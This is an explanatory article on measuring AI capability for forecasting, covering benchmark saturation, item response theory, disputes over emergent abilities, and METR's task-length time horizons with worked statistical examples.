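# Open-ended measures of AI capability for forecasting

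## Why pass rates are hard to extrapolate

Open-ended measures of AI capability score AI systems on a scale with no fixed maximum. Researchers devised them because the usual score cannot go above 100%. Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. An item may be a school arithmetic problem, a multiple-choice chemistry question, or a software bug that the system has to fix. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of items that a system solves.

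AI forecasters would like to plot a measure of capability against time and extend the line. This requires a measure that keeps rising as long as systems improve. The main candidates are the length of tasks a system can complete, sets of expert problems graded by difficulty, and indices that combine many benchmarks on one scale.

A pass rate is easy to compute and check, and it works well for comparing two systems that took the same test in the same month. Over several years, however, pass rates reach the ends of their scale. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Its dynamic range is the span of ability over which it can tell systems apart, between the level where systems fail nearly every item and the level where they solve nearly all of them.

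Scores that the research organisation Epoch AI collected for three mathematics benchmarks illustrate how narrow the span can be. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains problems in the style of an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and FrontierMath contains problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians.

| System | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
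|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | – | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K easily separates Llama 2-7B from GPT-4 but leaves almost no room to measure improvement beyond GPT-4. The competition problems begin to distinguish models roughly where GSM8K stops doing so, and they too were nearly saturated two and a half years after GPT-4. No column in the table distinguishes models across the whole period. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate in one to three years.

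### The logistic curve

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods that grew up around school and psychological testing, describes what happens between the two ends. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together, from the record of who solved what. Its most common form gives the probability P that a system solves an item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

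Here C is the system's ability, D is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. A large a makes the curve nearly a step, and a small a makes it a long gentle slope. The S-shaped logistic curve is the link function, the assumed rule that turns ability minus difficulty into a probability. It is an assumption, though a convenient one, because it becomes a straight line when rewritten in log-odds:

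ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(C − D)

A hypothetical benchmark has 400 items, all of the same difficulty and with a = 1, and a laboratory tests a new system on it each year. The first system's ability equals the items' difficulty, and each later system is exactly one unit abler than the last. The expected pass rates are then 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98%. Ability rises by the same amount each year, and the odds of solving an item grow by the same factor of about 2.7, but the yearly gains in pass rate shrink from 23 percentage points to 15, 7 and 3. Anyone who looked only at the pass rates would think that progress was slowing to a stop.

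A straight line through pass rates underestimates progress when scores are low and overestimates it when they are high. In the years before the example starts, the same laboratory would have scored about 2%, 5%, 12% and 27%. A forecaster who drew a line through the 5% and 12% would expect 19% the next year and 26% the year after, but the systems would score 27% and 50%. A line through 50% and 73% gives 96% and then an impossible 119%, while the actual scores are 88% and 95%.

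Plotting log-odds instead of pass rates corrects the shape of the trend, but it can't add information that is missing from the test results. The standard error of an estimated log-odds is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)), where n is the number of items and P is the pass rate. With 400 items, it is 0.10 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.36 at 98%. In the middle of the range, one unit of log-odds is the difference between 200 and 292 solved items. Going from about 98% to about 99% is also roughly one unit, but it only reduces the failures from seven to three, which can easily happen by chance. The standard error of the pass rate shrinks from 2.5 percentage points at 50% to 0.7 at 98%, so a score near the ceiling looks more precise even though it carries less information about ability. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds and supports only a lower bound on ability.

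Pass rates on real tests are also harder to interpret near the extremes. On multiple-choice items with four options, guessing alone yields about 25%, so the curve has a floor well above zero. Marking errors lower the ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's finding that many of the frequently failed items in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, came with tests that rejected working solutions. If 2% of a test's items have a faulty answer key, a score of 98% doesn't show whether a system has reached the test's ceiling or would still have real failures to fix on a larger set.

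A designer can extend the dynamic range by mixing easy and hard items, but this makes the ability estimate less precise for systems in the middle. Suppose the 400 difficulties are spread evenly from four units below the old common value to four units above it. For a system in the middle, the standard error of the ability estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.14, because many items are now far too easy or too hard for it. For a system five units above the middle, the standard error falls from 0.61 to 0.27. This trade-off is good for a forecaster, who cares about the distant system. However, the range is still limited, and somebody has to write the hard items before any system can solve them.

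### How fast the range runs out

Scores on the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles show how quickly pass rates can rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the first version appeared in 2019, the winner of its first competition, in 2020, scored about 20%, and the best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5%. The second version appeared in March 2025, and that year's winning entry scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%.

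The third version, ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026. It consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even what counts as winning. The score is a percentage, like a pass rate, but it also depends on how many moves a system makes compared with people. Human testers could solve every game, while the foundation put the leading AI systems below 1%. At the start of June the best score was 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A straight line through those two points would have reached 2 or 3% by September. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

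That was on the standard setup, which lets a system carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. On an adapted setup, which preserves the system's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, the same model scored 99.9%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already described in July the effect of such settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

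Scores on the adapted setup rose from near the minimum to near the maximum in about six months, while scores on the standard setup still have some room to rise. The September results also show how saturation can hide the effect of reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several effort levels. On the standard setup, its scores rose with effort, as expected, from 38.6% at medium to 54.8% at high, 59.3% at extra-high and 62.7% at maximum. On the adapted setup, the corresponding scores were 98.4, 99.9, 98.4 and 98.6%, from which nobody could tell that more effort helps. A forecaster who mixed scores from the two setups in one chart would also mistake a change in test conditions for a change in the systems.

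ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, but Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks as having high or very high saturation. They measured saturation with an index based on the scores of the top five models on each benchmark. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. It is 1 when the top five models are level and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. All 29 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of them had an index of at least 0.9.

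"Nearly half" is a fair summary of that result, but the figure depends on how the standard error is calculated. The formula uses the square root of the number of items, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, so a 400-item test counts as a 20-item test. If the top model on that test scores 92% and the fifth 88%, the index is 0.84, in the high band. With the full 400 items in the formula, it would be 0.03, in the low band. In the paper's own check using full item counts, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking is therefore much more robust to this choice than the share of benchmarks above any given threshold.

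The index also measures only how close the leading systems' scores are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where those scores are also close to the ceiling, from stagnation, where they are level at some lower score. The formula uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish the two. The difference matters for forecasting because a better system could still pull ahead on a stagnant benchmark, whereas a saturated one has little room left for improvement.

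Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. This difference was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis of all the factors. The other was size. Tests with more items had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula for the index includes the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. Keeping the test items secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to tell whether secrecy helps. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age.

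A score near 100% on a valid test of a well-defined skill may simply mean that systems have mastered the skill. A saturated test can also provide evidence beyond its score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to rank models by how they solved items that the leading models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict each new model's ability on harder items. The squared error was about a fifth of what they got by assuming that every new model was as able as the average earlier one. But when calibrated on models from late 2024, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, whose arrival is the sort of change a forecaster would most like to catch.

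### Smooth progress that looks sudden

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) drew attention to tasks whose pass-rate curves start out flat, because small language models fail at them, and rise only for larger models. It concluded that nobody could have predicted those abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that were generally true, trend-based forecasting would be unreliable.

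*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness came mostly from all-or-nothing marking. One of its examples is the addition of two four-digit numbers, where an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are roughly independent across digits, it gets an answer of L digits right with probability of about p^L. As p rises in even steps from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the pass rate for a five-digit answer goes from 3 to 8, 17, 33 and 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 0.5.

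"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using four models of the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy jumped suddenly with model size, but the same answers showed steady improvement when scored by the number of edits needed to correct them. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. A model with a success rate below 0.25% would average less than one correct answer on a 400-item test, so some models that seemed to have a success rate of zero had a small one. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of them all-or-nothing.

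*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism using a hidden continuous score Z and a threshold τ. The benchmark measures only the probability that Z exceeds τ, and this probability can rise sharply while Z rises smoothly.

Some researchers have since disputed that the softer score is the relevant one. Wei replied in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. In the same article, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the 2023 paper gives no way to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports contrary evidence from models tested at successive stages of training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that the models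 gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, began to rise sharply only after their general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level, just as accuracy did. A survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still treats the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

The arithmetic of all-or-nothing marking is sound and explains many of the early jumps, but it doesn't show that every jump is an artefact. Even where the hidden score is smooth, a forecaster who wants to know when systems will add correctly has to convert it back into whole correct answers, which requires knowing the curve that relates the two. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that performance on particular tasks is usually noisier than the general prediction error, or takes more computing power to fit accurately.

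### What forecasters ask for instead

How far one can extrapolate a measure depends partly on its type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. A pass rate is a ratio scale for the number of items solved but only an ordinal scale for ability, since the step from 50% to 60% need not match the step from 88% to 98%. The ability C in the logistic curve is closer to an interval scale because, if the curve is right, a one-unit increase changes the log-odds on a given item by the same amount at every level of ability. Its zero is arbitrary, since adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged.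 Whether equal steps on any of these scales are equal gains in ability is a harder question that needs its own section.

A replacement for the pass rate would ideally have five properties.

- It has a long range. It should still separate systems some years from now, and reach far enough down to include systems from some years ago, because a trend needs a past as well as a future.
- Its unit means something outside the test. An hour of skilled human work does, which is the attraction of time horizons, the length of task that a system is predicted to complete with a stated probability. A point on an abstract index needs a translation.
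- Its trend is smooth and simple, ideally a straight line on an ordinary or a logarithmic axis. With a dozen data points, a curve with several adjustable parameters can fit the past and lead almost anywhere.
- Its values are comparable across years. Either the items and the test conditions stay the same, or somebody has to establish how the old and the new ones relate. The two ARC-AGI-3 setups show how much can hang on the conditions alone.
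- Its upkeep is affordable. The ARC Prize Foundation set up an in-house game studio to make ARC-AGI-3 and tried the games out on people before using them, and within months one model had scored 99.9%. Writing and checking new tasks takes so much time and money that, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* observes, updates struggle to keep up with the models.

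## Task length as a unit of capability

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, measures systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person takes to do them. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an estimated 50% chance of completing a software task that would take such a person two hours.

In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, said the team wanted a scale for AI progress that would outlast any single benchmark. People could then compare the systems of 2017 with those of 2025 without judging informally how much harder the later tests were. The time a task takes a person works as a scale for both periods, since a typical language puzzle from the 2010s takes a few seconds and a hard programming task takes hours.

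Anchoring means tying an ability score to an outside quantity with its own unit. The Lexile scale anchors reading ability to text difficulty, which it rates by sentence length and word rarity. A reader's score is the text difficulty at which they should understand about 75% of what they read, so a teacher can use it to choose a book. METR rates a task by how long it takes a human, and an AI system's score is the length of tasks that it should have a 50% chance of completing.

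In effect, METR replaces the difficulty D in the logistic equation of item response theory with the logarithm of human time, so the ability C becomes the logarithm of the time horizon. Because METR fixes the difficulties beforehand instead of estimating them along with the abilities, it can compute each system's horizon separately, and adding a new system does not change the scores of the others. The drawback is that the method uses human time as a proxy for difficulty, and human time tracks difficulty more closely for some tasks than for others.

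Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised one such worry. People who can solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as other people multiply 67 by 34, but far fewer people can solve one. Rein replied that METR wanted to leave expertise out. He said models could already answer questions that few people can, but still failed at ordinary jobs with many steps. He thought that with expertise set aside, length comes closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative.

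### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of software work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Programming, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
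| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research |

One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script, a kind of small program, from four file names such as "run.sh" and "run.txt". People take about three seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks starts with a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The system has to make it about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking any of its functions.

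METR wrote the SWAA tasks for this study because GPT-3 solved none of the longer tasks, and measuring a trend back to 2019 required tasks that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could sometimes do. The task writers did not run any AI models on the questions until they had finished, so they could not tailor the questions to the models' strengths or weaknesses. A program scores every task in all three sets.

METR then measured how long people took, using more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. They were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the human time themselves.

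A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. The geometric mean suits completion times because they tend to vary by factors, with a few people taking several times as long as the rest. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, estimated in a note for METR (2026) that ordinary averages would have made the task times about 25% longer.

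Leaving out the failed attempts matters more for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours, but the geometric mean of the successes leaves this out. Kwa and colleagues therefore think their longest tasks may take people longer than the ratings indicate, in which case the measured horizons are too short. They still excluded failures because many had causes that don't apply to AI systems. For example, the pay scheme rewarded people for making a quick guess or giving up early on a task they might not finish.

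METR treated RE-Bench tasks differently because they have no natural finishing point. People had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR set the human time at eight hours. It counted an AI system as successful if the system matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then ran each AI system about eight times on each task. Each system was a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. METR counted each run as a success or a failure, using a threshold for tasks with graded scores. GPT-2 could not use the scaffold, so METR entered zeros for it on the longer tasks.

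Finally, they fitted a logistic curve for each system:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · log₂(t)

P is the probability of success and t is the human time. The slope β is the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length, and α sets the curve's position along the time axis. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n to keep large families from dominating, so nine variants of one puzzle count as much as three unrelated tasks.

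Each system has its own slope, whereas standard item response theory assigns a discrimination parameter to each item. As a result, the curves of two systems can cross. One system may do better on short tasks and the other on long ones, and which has the longer horizon then depends on the chosen probability of success.

The curves fit fairly well, but success rates jump between the SWAA tasks, which all take less than a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which take longer. Few tasks fall near the boundary, so horizons of around a minute are poorly measured. METR estimates the uncertainty by drawing many random samples of task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve to each. An unusually easy sample of tasks lengthens every system's horizon, so comparisons between systems are more reliable than any single horizon.

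### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. A forum post by tdko also gives its 80% horizon, 25 minutes. These two figures determine the whole fitted curve.

The log-odds of success are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 at 25 minutes, where the success rate is 80%, and 0 at 137 minutes, where it is 50%. That increase in task length is a factor of 5.48, or 2.45 doublings, so the log-odds fall by 1.39/2.45, or about 0.56, per doubling. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success fall to about 57% of what they were.

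GPT-5's predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A task that takes a person one hour is 1.19 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds of success are 0.56 × 1.19 = 0.67, which corresponds to a success rate of about 66%. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the horizon, which gives log-odds of −1.01 and a success rate of about 27%.

The discussion under tdko's post gives 95% intervals of 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. The second interval is proportionally wider, with its upper end about eight times its lower end. The percentages for one-hour and eight-hour tasks are therefore best read as describing the central curve, and the true rates could be well above or below them.

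### What the number does not mean

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the system can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new results, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They write code faster, often get it right on the first attempt, and have less to look up. Running for days on a task that a person would finish in ten minutes would not lengthen a system's horizon.

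Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour by taking one each. METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex program, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In his note for METR, Kwa describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, meaning work that has to be done in order.

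The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have come out the same way on only about 3% of them.

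This matters to anyone who plans to rerun failed tasks. If every task were a coin toss, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. With METR's three groups, if the mixed group's average success rate is 50%, a second attempt would raise the overall rate to 58% at most. The fitted percentage mainly reflects which tasks a system can do, and luck matters less.

Finally, the hours measure how long a task would take a capable outsider. Kwa and colleagues tested this with real repairs to one of METR's programs. The people who maintained the program fixed one problem in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor took 81 minutes. Across the repairs with timings for both groups, contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems succeeded about as often as their horizons predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but less often than predicted when it was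 based on the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and an experienced employee might do the same work in 20 minutes. It also refers to software work, and horizons can be very different in other domains or on messier tasks.

### Choosing a reliability level

METR chose to report the horizon at a 50% success rate mainly because that is the easiest to estimate. The 50% horizon depends little on the slope of the curve, but horizons at higher success rates depend heavily on it. If GPT-5's curve were a fifth flatter but still crossed 50% at 137 minutes, its 80% horizon would fall from 25 to 16 minutes, and its 99% horizon from about half a minute to 7 seconds.

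The original study also reported 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate. Similar growth rates are expected if the slope stays roughly constant from one model to the next, since all the horizons then grow by the same factor.

That agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. In his note for METR, Kwa points out that the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons all come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. If a system improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR had too few tasks to fit one.

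The details of the fit affect even the 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values meant to stabilise the fit. According to a note on modelling assumptions from METR (2026), the correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. For example, according to a comment in tdko's thread, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14.5 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizons rose slightly.

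Instead of a fixed success rate, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the task length up to which an AI system is more reliable than people, which is where the two success curves cross. This has some appeal because people don't complete every task either, but METR's data are a poor guide to how reliable people are. When Kwa and colleagues applied their own method to the people they had timed, the human 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up. A measure based on the crossing point would count those early exits as a limit of human ability, so AI systems would appear to overtake people too soon.

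For practical use, the success rate to require depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer with good automated tests can easily discard a bad attempt, so 50% may be enough. Kwa notes that some tasks need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating, because failures are dangerous or hard to spot.

### Do AI systems have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI system has a constant chance of failing during each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then decline with task length like the radioactivity of a decaying element, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. Under this simple rule, the 50% horizon would determine all the others.

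If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

P = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. A system that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of all two-day tasks, because it would have to get through both days. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p as a fraction of h:

t/h = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

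If an AI system's chance of failure per unit of task time is constant, its 80% time horizon (the length of task it completes with 80% reliability) is 0.223/0.693, or about 1/3, of its 50% horizon. The fraction is about 1/7 for 90% reliability and 0.01005/0.693, or about 1/70, for 99%. Beyond that, each extra nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

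Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. This would also suggest that AI systems rarely recover from their mistakes. The rule has one parameter per system, while the logistic curve has two, and Ord judged by eye that it fitted METR's data about as well. The rule implies that the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, but the measured 80% horizons were somewhat shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's comparison, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 1/4, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 is further from 1/3.

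Hamilton (2026) tested the rule with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. Its extra parameter, k, lets the failure rate change with task length. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a k below 1 means the rate falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant rate.

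The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot far from it. The table shows what each curve implies for GPT-5. All three pass through 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes. The logistic and Weibull curves also pass through 80% at 25 minutes, which requires a k of about 0.67 for the Weibull.

| Human time | Logistic | Constant failure rate | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% | 80% |
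| 1 hour | 66% | 74% | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 9% | 20% |
| 99% horizon | about 30 seconds | about 2 minutes | about 15 seconds |

The constant-rate model predicts the highest success rates on short tasks and the lowest on long ones. The logistic and Weibull curves are nearly identical in the middle, and the available data can't show which is more accurate. When Hamilton fitted both to the full results, each was the better fit for seven of the 14 models. But at 99%, the fitted curves are much further apart than the two in the table. Ord finds that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic one, and concludes that horizons at this level are very uncertain.

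Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that differences in difficulty between tasks can produce a k below 1 even when the failure rate within each task is constant. The success curves therefore cannot show that AI systems become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose a system has a constant failure rate in every task, with a half-life of one hour for half of the tasks and ten hours for the other half. It would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 72% at one hour would give only 7% at eight. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the tasks with the longer half-life. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

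Zhao proves that a logistic success curve could come entirely from such a mixture whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5. But a mixture that included tasks with rising failure rates could produce the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If every task had its own constant failure rate, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría, based on METR's data, that found it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Runs of the same task succeed or fail together more often than constant rates would allow, and falling rates would make the mismatch worse. Zhao's own tests on METR's original data also suggest this for five leading models, but on the enlarged task suite the result depends on how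 METR obtained the human times.

Failure rates may therefore rise during a task, or the time humans take may be too rough a measure of a task's difficulty. Distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that test the same task at several lengths. Until then, the curves can predict success rates across a mixed set of tasks but do little to explain why models fail at long ones.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

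Many uses of AI need close to 99% reliability. METR could calculate a 99% horizon for any system from the fitted curve, but it doesn't publish one because its tasks can't test whether the figure is right. In his note for METR, Kwa estimates that actually measuring it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion times. Even then, a system with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three of the 300 on average, and the number could easily vary by chance from zero to six. The original study had only 170 tasks in total, covering human completion times from one second to 30 hours.

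The tasks have to be diverse because rare failures may come from rare kinds of task. A system might handle 300 similar tasks perfectly and still fail on a kind of task that turns up once in a hundred real jobs.

They would also have to be very short, since even GPT-5's estimated 99% horizon is well under a minute. Such tasks are hard to design and time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On even shorter tasks, human time may measure little besides this overhead unless the timing excludes it.

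METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as 50% and 80% horizons. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on the rarest failures declining as fast as ordinary ones, and no one has enough data to check whether they do.

Faulty tasks would spoil a measurement of the 99% horizon even if the test included thousands of tasks. A few broken tasks barely change the 50% horizon, but if they capped every system's score at 98%, every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero, as Kwa points out in a note.

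## How far up a time horizon can be read

A time horizon can be any number of hours, but until November 2026 METR's longest tasks took about 30. A 100-hour horizon has a clear meaning, two and a half weeks of full-time work, but tasks of 30 hours or less can't show whether a system has reached it, so the test has a ceiling like any other benchmark.

The ceiling is easy to miss because the fitted curve gives a horizon whether or not any tasks are that long. In a March 2026 note on the assumptions behind its estimates, METR tried counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours, even though no task in the altered data was longer than that. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the long horizons don't come from a few tasks whose lengths were badly overestimated. But it also means that the curves for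 those models reached 50% only beyond the longest task in the altered data.

### Why the 50% point becomes unstable

The 50% horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted line for the log-odds of success crosses zero. The estimate is well constrained when a system fails many of the longer tasks, because there are then plenty of tasks on both sides of the crossing point. But if the system solves most of the longest tasks, the crossing point is near or beyond the end of the data, and a small change in the line's slope moves it a long way.

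The table gives success rates for two hypothetical systems, at only two task lengths each. For both systems, the success rate on the longer tasks varies by five percentage points in either direction.

| System | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 70% at 15 minutes | 35% at 2 hours | 50 minutes |
| Weaker | 70% at 15 minutes | 40% at 2 hours | 61 minutes |
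| Weaker | 70% at 15 minutes | 45% at 2 hours | 81 minutes |
| Stronger | 80% at 1 hour | 55% at 8 hours | 11 hours |
| Stronger | 80% at 1 hour | 60% at 8 hours | 19 hours |
| Stronger | 80% at 1 hour | 65% at 8 hours | 43 hours |

The weaker system's horizon varies by a factor of 1.6 and the stronger system's by a factor of almost four. If the suite has 30 tasks of around eight hours, five percentage points is only one or two tasks. The errors are also lopsided, since solving 65% of the eight-hour tasks instead of 60% adds 24 hours to the stronger system's horizon, while solving 55% removes about eight. If the system solved 80% of the eight-hour tasks too, the line would be flat and would never reach 50%, so the horizon would be infinite.

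### From Time Horizon 1.1 to the 16-hour limit

In January 2026, METR tried to raise the ceiling with a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Four of the new estimates appear below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

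| Model | 50% horizon in hours, original suite | 50% horizon in hours, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 (0.5–1.6) | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) |
| o3 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |

The additional long tasks narrowed the interval most for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the comparison. Its upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the new suite also changed what METR was measuring. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model hadn't changed, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Because the horizons of recent models rose and those of older models fell, the estimated doubling time since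 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

METR also changed its testing software at the same time, but this mattered less. It ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, a small difference compared with the width of its interval.

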